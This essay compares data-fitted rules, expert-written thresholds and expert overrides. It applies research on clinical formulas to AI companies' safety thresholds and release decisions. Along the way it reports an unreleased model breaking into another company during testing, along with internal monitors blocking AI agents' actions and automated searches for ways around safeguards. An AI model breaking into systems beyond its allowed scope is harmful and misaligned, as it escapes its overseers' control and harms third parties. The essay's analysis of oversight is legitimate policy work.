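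Later events have tested some expert predictions about AI. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on long-term risks to humanity. Some were superforecasters and others were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both groups had underestimated progress in AI.

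A more recent survey supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth round of a panel survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The expert panel's median forecast was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

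Nobody can score those dates yet, but benchmark results come sooner. In another 2026 report on the panel, the Institute said that recent results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Summaries of such surveys can leave a lot out, though. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the Institute's blog post on an earlier round was much less nuanced than the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the question, which was when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting.

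The panel also forecast progress on METR's measure of task length. METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, so it may never be clear whether forecasts beyond that point were right. Rapid progress can therefore leave experts without feedback, as well as make their experience out of date.

Two sets of forecasts that err in the same direction are a reason for concern about forecasters' ability to predict what AI models will be able to do next year. Judging whether the model at hand is safe is a different skill. Reviewers can test the finished model instead of guessing its abilities, and someone who predicted every benchmark score correctly might know nothing about its safeguards. Underestimating progress does the most damage when a safety decision depends on a forecast, such as when a company decides how soon it will need stronger safeguards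 or how long its test results will remain reliable.

### If AI risk is too irregular for rules as well

Defenders of expert judgment can reply that a subject too irregular for intuition may also be too irregular for rules. Kahneman and Klein support part of this reply, saying that building a formula requires confidence in the list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change. Nobody could fit a trustworthy formula for catastrophes caused by AI models, because they fail at least three of these requirements. There is no set of measured outcomes and no body of similar cases, and conditions are not stable.

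Still, rules can work on tasks where people fail. Kahneman and Klein argue that rules have a large advantage when cues are weak but real, partly because statistical analysis can detect faint patterns that people tend to miss. Political forecasting is an example, even though Kahneman and Klein describe it as practically unpredictable. The average expert in Tetlock's original study did slightly worse than formulas that predicted more of the same, according to Cato Unbound. Collins's *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* reports that more sophisticated statistical models beat the experts by a wide margin.

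Those formulas had past events to extrapolate from. Before the first catastrophe, a formula that predicts more of the same will put the risk at zero, and it will appear accurate until a catastrophe occurs. In the long-range study, specialists on nuclear weapons easily beat a rule of this kind over ten and 25 years. So the reply is largely right about the probability of a catastrophe, but it does not give experts an advantage there, because neither experts nor rules have demonstrated any accuracy in estimating that probability.

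It is less convincing for the other tasks. A company could decide in advance to hold back any model whose safeguards its testers can break within 100 hours of work. This rule would use the testers' skill at a task where they get good feedback, without requiring anyone to estimate the chance of a disaster. People would still have to decide whether 100 hours was the right limit.

Kahneman and Klein disagree about how useful written procedures are in such conditions. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein accepts checklists for repetitive tasks in predictable settings, such as preparing an aircraft for takeoff. In a complex and ambiguous situation, he says, a checklist can specify what to do if a condition is met, but judging whether the condition has been met takes expertise. Anthropic ran into this difficulty when it found that ruling out a capability threshold required subjective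 assessments.

Kahneman thinks people need checklists most in unpredictable situations. He would use them to check the decision process, such as whether the evidence comes from several sources or from one source repeated, and whether the leader's opinion has influenced everyone else. He claims only that this might keep people from being too sure of the final judgment, not that it would make the judgment correct.

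## Rules fitted to data and rules written by experts

A company might hold back any AI model whose safeguards its testers can break within 100 hours. It could estimate that cut-off from the records of earlier models, which would make this a fitted rule, or experienced people could pick a number that seems sensible to them. An *expert-written rule* is one whose criteria and cut-offs experts chose without outcome data. Most of the formulas that matched or beat experts in the research were fitted rules, while the thresholds in AI policies come almost entirely from experts.

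### How to build a fitted rule

Suppose a hospital wants a rule that predicts which patients will have to come back within 30 days of going home. It starts with cases whose outcomes it knows, such as 4,000 patients who left last year, of whom 400 came back. For each patient, it records only what staff knew on the day the patient went home. It is easy to include later information by mistake, such as a call about pain that the patient made a week after going home. The rule would then look accurate on last year's patients but be useless for new ones, because staff don't have that information when a patient leaves.

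A statistical program then finds the weights. In logistic regression, a common method, each cue multiplies the odds of the outcome. Suppose a patient with no warning signs has odds of 1 to 19 of coming back, a 5 percent chance. If living alone doubles the odds and another recent hospital stay triples them, a patient with both has odds of 6 to 19, or a 24 percent chance.

The hospital also needs a cut-off, which depends on costs as well as risk. Say a nurse's home visit costs $200, a return to the hospital costs $10,000, and visits prevent one return in five. The average saving from a visit is then $2,000 times the patient's chance of coming back, so a visit pays for itself if that chance is above 10 percent.

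In the last step, *validation*, the hospital applies the finished rule, unchanged, to new patients. If only 15 percent of the patients with a predicted risk of 24 percent come back, the rule overestimates the risk, perhaps because of overfitting or because the patients have changed. The builders of the parole score checked it on other prisoners released in the same year, which could reveal overfitting but not whether the score would still work ten years later.

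The number of bad outcomes limits how many cues a fitted rule can reliably use, however many cases there are in total. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten bad outcomes for each cue. With 400 returning patients, the hospital can weigh dozens of cues. If only four of its 4,000 patients had come back, it could not reliably weigh even one.

### An expert-written rule that data later supported

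In 1952 the American anesthesiologist Virginia Apgar proposed a way to judge a newborn's condition one minute after birth. She listed the visible signs of that condition and kept five that staff could check without interfering with the baby's care. Each sign gets zero, one or two points.

| Sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | None | Under 100 beats a minute | 100 or more |
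| Breathing | None | Slow or irregular | Good, with a strong cry |
| Muscle tone | Limp | Some bending of the limbs | Active movement |
| Response to stimulation | None | Grimace | Cry, cough or sneeze |
| Color | Blue or pale | Pink body, blue hands and feet | Pink all over |

Apgar gave the five signs equal weight, as Dawes later did in his formulas, instead of estimating the weights from data. Staff now usually repeat the score at five minutes, and researchers can use decades of births to check how well it predicts survival.

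In 2001 Brian Casey and two colleagues published a study of about 150,000 births at a Dallas hospital. Among full-term babies with a five-minute Apgar score of 0 to 3, 244 in 1,000 died within 28 days, compared with 0.2 in 1,000 among those who scored 7 to 10. For premature babies, the figures were 315 and 5 in 1,000. Doctors presumably worked hardest to save the babies with low scores, so the differences might have been even larger without treatment.

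The score therefore ranks babies well, but babies with similar scores can have very different risks of death. A premature baby who scores 7 or more is about 25 times as likely to die as a full-term baby with a similar score. Apgar could not have worked out those probabilities from experience alone, but nobody needed them to use the score for its main purpose, drawing attention to babies who might need help at once.

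### Thresholds in AI policies

The simplest threshold for AI models is in the EU's AI Act, which gives the developer of a general-purpose model extra duties if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The developer can try to persuade the European Commission that its model should be exempt. A standard estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, while training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

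This cut-off was based on the size of existing models. When EU negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, the Commission said it captured the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. Two months earlier, a US executive order, since revoked, had set a reporting line for most models at 10²⁶, ten times higher. No record of harm could have shown which line was better. Developers also keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed line may miss models that are more capable than those it was meant to catch.

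The EU's 2025 code of practice for these models, by contrast, requires companies that sign it to define tiers of risk in terms of a model's abilities. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Each company chooses the content of its own tiers.

The companies' own thresholds are mostly descriptions in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version found for this comparison, took effect in July. Its first threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A model reaches the second if a well-funded team working on new weapons of this kind could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The third covers AI systems with enough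 access and independence that they could plausibly sabotage the work of the people relying on them. The fourth covers the automation of research, including AI research.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each type of danger. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at the Critical level could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, by analyzing the main ways a model could cause severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities each would require.

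All three companies therefore started by imagining routes to disaster. This is a sensible way to choose what to look for, much as Apgar's knowledge of newborns helped her choose five signs, but it gives no way to check whether the cut-off is in the right place. For example, the companies set different thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's requires the pace of progress to double. OpenAI's Critical level includes a jump from one generation of models to the next in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires progress to be "substantially" faster than in the past, without giving a number.

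The table separates what a calculation could settle in some of these thresholds from what someone has to interpret.

| Threshold | What a calculation can settle | What someone has to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| EU computing line | Whether training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Borderline items, such as computing used to produce training data |
| EU code's risk tiers | Depends on the measures the company chooses | Which tiers are appropriate |
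| Anthropic, known types of weapon | Scores on related tests | What counts as significant help |
| Anthropic, AI research | Growth of a chosen index of ability | The right baseline, the cause of the growth and what to expect next |
| OpenAI, Critical level for AI research | Time between two models | Whether the second is a full generation better |
| OpenAI, Critical level for hacking | Number of test systems broken into | Whether the tests resemble well-defended real systems |
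| Google DeepMind, weapons | Scores on related tests | Whether the help would add harm on a severe scale |

Only the first row is close to a mechanical rule, and it has the weakest connection to danger. The other rows describe the danger more directly, but someone has to decide what their words mean.

Experts also rewrite these descriptions often. In April 2026, the second weapons threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) covered models that could significantly help make weapons with effects "far beyond" those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. By July, it covered weapons with effects as bad as COVID-19 or worse, which includes more weapons. But the model also had to be able to replace a leading specialist, which is arguably a stricter test of its help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to this threshold and the one for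 AI research since the previous report. The new wording may well be better, but nobody can confirm that with outcome data.

OpenAI is making substantive changes to its safety framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company decided in August that the framework no longer fitted its models. It had found that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and another unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A safeguard that applies only above a certain level of ability fails when someone wrongly judges a model to be below that level.

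### When a threshold contains a number

Anthropic's threshold for AI research looks more exact than the others. A model reaches it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company can also cross it through a "dramatic acceleration", meaning that the pace of progress in AI abilities at least doubles and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, improvements in computing and methods normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, so doubling the pace would multiply it by about 81, as two ordinary years would.

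After readers pointed out that "double" was ambiguous, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the pace of progress, not the productivity of its researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Progress, as measured by an index of benchmark scores, had sped up by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025. If researcher productivity were the test and the employees' estimates were even roughly right, Anthropic would already be well past double.

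The 1.9 estimate comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research with access to private data. The estimate's 95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes the threshold of 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's broader estimate of the acceleration, which has a wider interval of about 1.3 to 3. The baseline is also uncertain. METR compared recent progress with progress before October 2025, but the policy requires a comparison with progress without significant help from AI. If AI was already helping before October 2025, the true factor would be higher.

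Unsurprisingly, then, well-informed people disagreed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the research and the policy that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

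A few days later Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold, but for a different reason. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's November 10 filing with the US financial regulator. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the policy covers both observed and expected acceleration. The words "or expect" allow the company to act before the danger arrives, but they also make the threshold depend partly on a forecast of AI progress, which experts have often got wrong.

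### Why nobody can fit a threshold for catastrophe

More data would not soon turn these thresholds into fitted rules. Suppose developers release 100 models and none causes a catastrophe. If each release has the same probability *p* of causing one, and the releases are independent, the probability of this clean record is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

This comes to 5 percent when *p* is about 2.95 percent. A higher risk would make a clean record even less likely, so the 95 percent upper bound on the risk is about 3 percent per release. Statisticians approximate this bound with the *rule of three*, which puts it at roughly 3/*n* after *n* cases with no bad outcome.

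The 3 percent figure is an upper bound, and the actual risk could be one in a million. But the record alone cannot rule out a risk of 2 percent, which most people would find far too high for a catastrophe. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe, or 750 years for a company that releases four models a year. Even that assumes every model is equally dangerous, but thresholds exist because newer models may be more dangerous than older ones.

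Fitting a threshold takes even more data than estimating an overall rate, because the data must show how risk rises with a model's test scores. If no model has caused a catastrophe, the observed rate is zero at every score. A program that chose the cut-off with the fewest errors would set it so high that the company never held a model back. One catastrophe would not help much. With one in 101 releases, the 95 percent interval for the average risk would run from about 0.03 to 5.4 percent, and a single case could not show which of the model's many features had mattered.

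### What could support a fitted rule instead

Companies could fit rules to lesser failures, which happen far more often than catastrophes. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes how Anthropic monitors the AI agents that do research and engineering inside the company. In August 2026 the agents made more than a billion decisions. A monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system flagged one or two transcripts per thousand, and staff reviewed about 50 high-priority cases a week.

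At that rate, reviewers would see about 2,600 serious cases a year, which is plenty for building a formula to predict which flagged cases are real problems. However, the formula would be predicting reviewers' opinions, so this would be a form of bootstrapping, and the formula would repeat any mistakes the reviewers share. The count of blocked decisions has a similar weakness, because it includes harmless actions that the monitor blocked by mistake and leaves out harmful ones that it missed.

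Successful attacks on safeguards are a clearer outcome, because a method of attack either gets past the safeguard or does not. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for ways around the company's safeguards. Anthropic compared the system with bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find such weaknesses, that it ran on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September 2026. A company could use the results of these attacks to predict how long a new safeguard will hold.

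The number of cases available for fitting a rule depends on what the rule decides. A million attacks on one model provide a million cases for a rule that sorts attacks, but only one case for a rule that decides which models to release. To learn whether a test score predicts safeguard failures after release, a company needs scores and failure records for many models. Several companies would probably have to pool their data, and they would first have to agree on what counts as a failure.

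Fitting a rule to past failures also requires noticing them. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. A rule fitted to the company's records from those months would have treated the classifiers as working when they were not.

A rule that predicts lesser failures well may still not predict greater harm. Doctors once gave some heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with many irregular beats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported in full in 1991, 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. Similarly, a company could reduce successful attacks by blocking thousands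 of clumsy ones, yet remain vulnerable to the one skilled attacker who could cause a catastrophe. Rules fitted to lesser failures are still useful for measuring those failures, and worsening results are a warning, but improving results are much weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

### From lists of controls to a "strong argument"

Anthropic at first tried to tie its thresholds to fixed consequences. Its early policies defined AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable.

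Some of the early requirements were numerical. In a review of its first year under them, Anthropic found that it had completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish a required safety margin, which was meant to cover models with six times the effective scale. Anthropic admitted that it had no technique for predicting such a margin with confidence and had relied on rough predictions. Nobody could measure the margin, although it mattered more than the deadline, which was easy to check but had little to do with danger.

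Anthropic loosened the policy in October 2024, drawing on the idea of a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It made a larger change in version 3.0, in February 2026, when it stopped listing the controls a developer must have for future levels of ability. Anthropic explains in an appendix to version 3.1 that it had found such lists "overly rigid" and prefers to specify the argument a developer should make.

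For the first weapons threshold, for example, a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. The policy includes measures that the argument will probably require, such as restrictions that are hard to get around, but the developer can argue for others. Anthropic keeps concrete controls for its existing models. It recommends the stricter standards for the whole industry but cannot promise to follow them if its competitors do not. It still makes a narrower commitment to delay a highly capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

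Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, has defended the change. He argues that the old requirements came from abstract ideas about what would make risk low, with too little attention to what the company could achieve. He thinks that protecting a model from theft by the best-equipped governments would have meant pausing development, possibly for years, while less careful companies continued. He has more faith in targets that are ambitious but achievable. In his view, the old policy made the company's defenses against misuse much stronger because many departments had to work toward one clear goal.

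Karnofsky also argues that attaching severe consequences to a threshold can make assessments less accurate, because the people who judge whether a model has crossed it are under pressure to conclude that it has not. He thinks people can be more honest in a report that only has to describe the risk. He also doubts that there is a single threshold to find. Anthropic adopted stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that a model's risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial and other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

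That last point is persuasive. There may be a wide gap between "we cannot show that it is safe" and "we can show that it is dangerous", and a rule has to specify what happens inside it. A rule can do that, for instance by treating every doubtful model as dangerous. Karnofsky objects to the sacrifices such a rule would require, which are a matter of values and competition rather than accuracy. His point about pressure is a good reason to separate the estimate of risk from the decision, but it does not show that the decision should have no rule. He also accepts that a flexible policy lets a company do very little as well as do the right thing.

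Mowshowitz's criticism is about what happens when an argument serves as the test. In thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, he reviews the August report and credits Anthropic with considering both its own total risk and the risk it adds to that from other developers. But he thinks Anthropic concedes versions of his objections in several places and keeps its conclusions anyway. He also finds it odd that hacking is not among the main dangers the report covers.

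Mowshowitz has found a real difference between the two approaches. If a policy requires ten controls and the company has nine, anyone can see that it has fallen short. But nothing in the policy determines how much weaker a conclusion should become when the company concedes an objection to the argument for it. The objection need not defeat the argument, since other evidence may outweigh it.

Reviewers have already disagreed about whether Anthropic's arguments are strong enough. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR did not think the company had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and suggests that outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. Even then, different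 outside reviewers could reach different verdicts.

A company may hold its models back even without a binding commitment. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This supports Karnofsky's view that flexibility does not rule out caution. But an outsider reading the policy could hardly have predicted when such a pause would come or what would end it.

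### Which findings apply to AI thresholds

Research on formulas gives some support to rules that experts write without data. Apgar's score and Dawes's equal-weight formulas both predicted well, although nobody had estimated their weights from data. So experts who know which test results signal danger can probably write a rule that ranks AI models roughly by risk.

Most AI thresholds, however, lack three features of those successes. The formulas gave the same answer whoever applied them, but two people can read "significantly help" differently. The formulas also added up several cues, so an error in one could partly cancel an error in another, whereas an AI threshold often depends on a single overall description. Finally, researchers could check the formulas' predictions against outcomes. The findings that formulas beat experts come from formulas that passed such a test, so they are not evidence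 that an untested threshold would also beat experts.

A company could supply the first two features itself. Its experts might choose five tests for a particular danger, give each result zero, one or two points according to written cut-offs, and add up the points, as Apgar did. They could score every new model this way and later compare its total with the number of times its safeguards failed. After twenty or thirty models, the company would have some idea whether higher totals went with more failures. It would still have no data on catastrophes to help it choose the total at which to hold a model back.

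## When an expert should depart from the rule

A company that scores its AI models on five tests may one day have a model with a low total and an alarming feature that none of the tests covers. Its reviewers then have to decide whether to follow the total or overrule it. Paul Meehl considered the same problem in his 1954 book and again in a 1957 essay, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*

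### The professor's broken leg

In Meehl's example, a sociologist wants to predict whether a professor will go to the movies tonight. His formula uses the professor's age, academic field and introversion score, and gives a probability of 90 percent. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now predict that he will stay home.

Broken legs are so rare that the sociologist found none among the 750 cases he used to build and check the formula, and he could not have given them a weight. But he doesn't need data on moviegoers with broken legs, because he knows from wide experience that people with serious injuries have trouble getting around, and that going to the movies requires it.

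This exception is sound because the fracture is too rare to be included in the formula, plain enough that a second doctor would find it too, and more important than everything in the formula combined. The formula already included introversion, so if the sociologist had overruled it because the professor was shy, he would have counted that trait twice.

Most other unusual facts are much weaker evidence. The professor may have a headache, or a friend may have told him that the movie is dull. Almost everyone has some such reason to stay home on any evening, so a person who looks for exceptions will find one in nearly every case. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and that their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. In 1957, Meehl had advised overruling a formula very seldom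 unless the reason was as clear as a broken leg.

### How often an override has to be right

Suppose a rule that chooses between two verdicts is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and experts reverse 100 of its verdicts. If the rule was wrong in 60 of those 100, the experts correct 60 errors and introduce 40, so the number of correct verdicts rises to 820. If the rule was wrong in only 40, the number falls to 780. Overriding such a rule improves accuracy only when the rule was wrong in more than half of the reversed cases.

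Improving on this rule by overriding it is hard, because the rule is wrong in only a fifth of cases. If experts reversed 100 of its 1,000 verdicts at random, they would correct about 20 errors and introduce about 80, leaving about 740 correct verdicts instead of 800. To break even, they have to find cases in which the rule is wrong half the time, which is two and a half times its usual error rate. If the rule were right 95 percent of the time, they would have to find cases in which it failed ten times as often as usual.

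The formula gave odds of 9 to 1 that the professor would go out, so a single fact makes staying home the better prediction only if it is more than nine times as common on evenings when such a person stays home as on evenings when he goes out. A broken leg easily meets that standard. If headaches are twice as common on evenings at home, a headache lowers the chance that he goes out only from 90 to about 82 percent.

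### When one error costs more

These calculations treat both errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that releasing a dangerous model costs 20 times as much as needlessly delaying a safe one. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected cost of releasing it is 20*p*. The expected cost of holding it back is 1 − *p*, because the delay is needless only if the model is safe. Release is therefore justified when

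20*p* < 1 − *p*

or when *p* is below 1/21, about 4.8 percent.

A reviewer can justify holding back a model that the rule would release if they think it has more than a 1 in 21 chance of being dangerous, but to release a model that the rule would hold back, they must be more than 95 percent sure that it is safe. The table applies these thresholds to 100 overrides of each kind, counting the harm from one needless delay as 1.

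| What the experts do | Times the rule was wrong | Change in correct verdicts | Change in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back 100 models that the rule would release | 10 | 80 fewer | 110 lower |
| Release 100 models that the rule would hold back | 90 | 80 more | 110 higher |

The overrides in the first row are worth making because they stop ten dangerous releases, even though the experts are wrong nine times out of ten. The experts in the second row do more harm than good despite being right nine times out of ten.

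This doesn't justify every cautious override. If only two of the 100 models in the first row were dangerous, holding them all back would avoid losses of 40 but cause losses of 98. A rule with a cut-off of 4.8 percent also already accounts for the greater loss from a dangerous release. If that rule puts a model's risk at 1 percent, a reviewer needs evidence about five times as common among dangerous models as among safe ones to push the estimate past the cut-off. Someone who holds the model back only because a mistake would be terrible counts that loss twice.

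The figure of 20 is only an example. It may be far too low for a catastrophe, and a higher figure would make the limit much stricter.

### Testing whether experts know something more

An override can help only if the expert knows something useful that the rule leaves out. The lens model's term *C* measures such knowledge against a linear formula, but a nonlinear formula using the same facts might do as well as the expert. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for knowledge that no rule based on the same facts could capture.

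Alur and colleagues used records of 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard points score for this decision uses nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse, and guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted a patient as needing admission if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

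Suppose two patients match on all nine facts, but only one needed admission, and the doctors admitted only one of them. A rule that uses only those nine facts cannot tell the two apart. If the doctors had no other useful information, they would admit the right patient in about half of such pairs, and swapping their two decisions would be as likely to help as to hurt.

Alur and colleagues examined 1,000 such matched pairs. In most of them, swapping the two decisions would have made no difference, because the doctors had made the same decision for both patients or both had the same outcome. In the other 44 pairs, a swap would have made the decisions worse 42 times and better twice, which is far too lopsided to be luck. The doctors must have been using information beyond the nine facts. For example, they may have asked about blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but are not part of the score.

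Judged only by overall accuracy, the rule would have looked better than the doctors. Admitting everyone with a score above 7 was right for 79 percent of patients, while the doctors' decisions were right for 55 percent. But that rule missed 27 percent of the patients who needed admission, and the doctors missed about 1 percent. When the cut-off was low enough for the rule to miss equally few, the doctors did slightly better. They correctly sent home 24 percent of the patients who did not need admission, compared with 19 percent for the rule.

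It is harder to tell which patients benefit from a doctor's opinion. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied 2,893 of the same patients and found that, for most scores, doctors' decisions remained informative among patients with the same score. The data were enough to show that doctors add information on average. But the nine facts divided the patients into 669 groups, most of which were too small to show which kinds of patient benefit.

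### Extra information can still lead to bad overrides

A study of chest X-rays shows why extra information may not be enough. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared three radiologists with eight algorithms at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung in 500 X-rays. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms were about equally accurate. On the 148 X-rays where all eight algorithms reported a collapse, the radiologists did better on the study's measure, a correlation between predictions and diagnoses. But they only had to score above zero to do so, because a method that gives every patient the same answer scores zero on that measure.

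The percentages that Alur and colleagues report imply that 106 of these 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. These counts are enough to calculate how well each radiologist would have done by overruling the algorithms.

| Radiologist | Verdicts reversed | Algorithms were wrong | Algorithms were right | Change in correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35 | 18 | 17 | 1 more |
| Second | 49 | 20 | 29 | 9 fewer |
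| Third | 15 | 8 | 7 | 1 more |

The radiologists' reversals were right 41 to 53 percent of the time, compared with about 28 percent for random reversals, so the radiologists probably saw something the algorithms had missed. Yet two of them ended up with only one more correct diagnosis each, and the third with nine fewer. If missing a collapsed lung is even a fifth worse than a false alarm, all three would have done more harm than good. The comparison may also favor the radiologists, because the "correct" diagnosis was the majority opinion of five other radiologists.

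A radiologist's disagreement could still be a good reason for a second scan, and it could also be an input to the rule. Alur and colleagues propose finding groups of cases that the algorithms cannot distinguish and using past outcomes to decide how much weight an expert's opinion deserves in each group. Where the opinion has no linear relationship with the outcomes, its weight is zero. This is similar to what the employer did by adding an overall impression to the candidates' test scores, except that data determine the weight.

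Experts can also differ from a rule because they use worse information. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) estimates that the decisions of people working alone contained about 15 percent of the useful information in a task, compared with 65 percent for an AI system. The AI's predictions depended more on whether a face flickered, while the people's answers depended more on whether someone had dark skin. When the people could see the AI's predictions, their share rose only to 30 percent.

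### Wrong scores and the wrong question

A good rule can fail because its inputs are wrong. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool that assigns a risk score from 1 to 20 to reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Hotline staff see the score when they decide whether to order an investigation. A software fault turned some of the tool's inputs into zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been.

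Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff ordered investigations for almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Staff seem to have been right to investigate the reports with too low a score more often, because more than half of the investigated families in that group went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families in that range.

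Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except among the highest scores. The tool marked the riskiest reports for "mandatory" investigation, although a supervisor could approve an exception. Staff ordered investigations for 66 percent of all marked reports and 57 percent of those marked by mistake, so they were somewhat more likely to override a mark when it was wrong.

The staff could look up the correct records themselves and had learned to judge reports before the tool existed. People who had always relied on the score might not have done as well. De-Arteaga and colleagues also judged the staff mainly by how closely they followed the corrected score. The study is good evidence that experienced people can catch a malfunction, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a tool that works.

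Another reason to depart from a rule is that it predicts something other than what the decision depends on. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial at another child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of social workers could see a risk score for some reported families but not for others. Children in families whose score was visible had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups.

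The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. The score predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, but the teams had to decide whether an investigation would help now. A family may have a high score because of its history even though nothing has changed since the last visit. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams made better decisions using the score than they would have made by following it alone. This estimate is less certain, because the trial had no group in which decisions were based on the score alone.

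It is harder still to show that an expert's extra knowledge made an action effective. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied advisers at Georgia State University who recorded 20 kinds of help for students. They looked for kinds of help that were associated with students' later results after accounting for the facts available to an algorithm. They found five, and estimate that about two thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly based on expert knowledge.

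Passing this test does not prove that the help worked. If advisers assign tutors to students who admit they are failing, tutoring will be associated with low grades even if it has no effect. Schechtman and colleagues show that one can never tell from such records alone whether the help worked. An AI company that adds a safeguard on a reviewer's advice has the same difficulty, because a year without incidents may mean that the safeguard worked or that it was unnecessary.

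### When the situation is new

A rule built for models that answer questions may be a poor guide to a model that can work alone for days, even if both models get the same test score. But experts' intuitions can also go out of date. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters learn to recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns over about a decade of serious play. If the knight moved differently, many of those patterns would mislead them.

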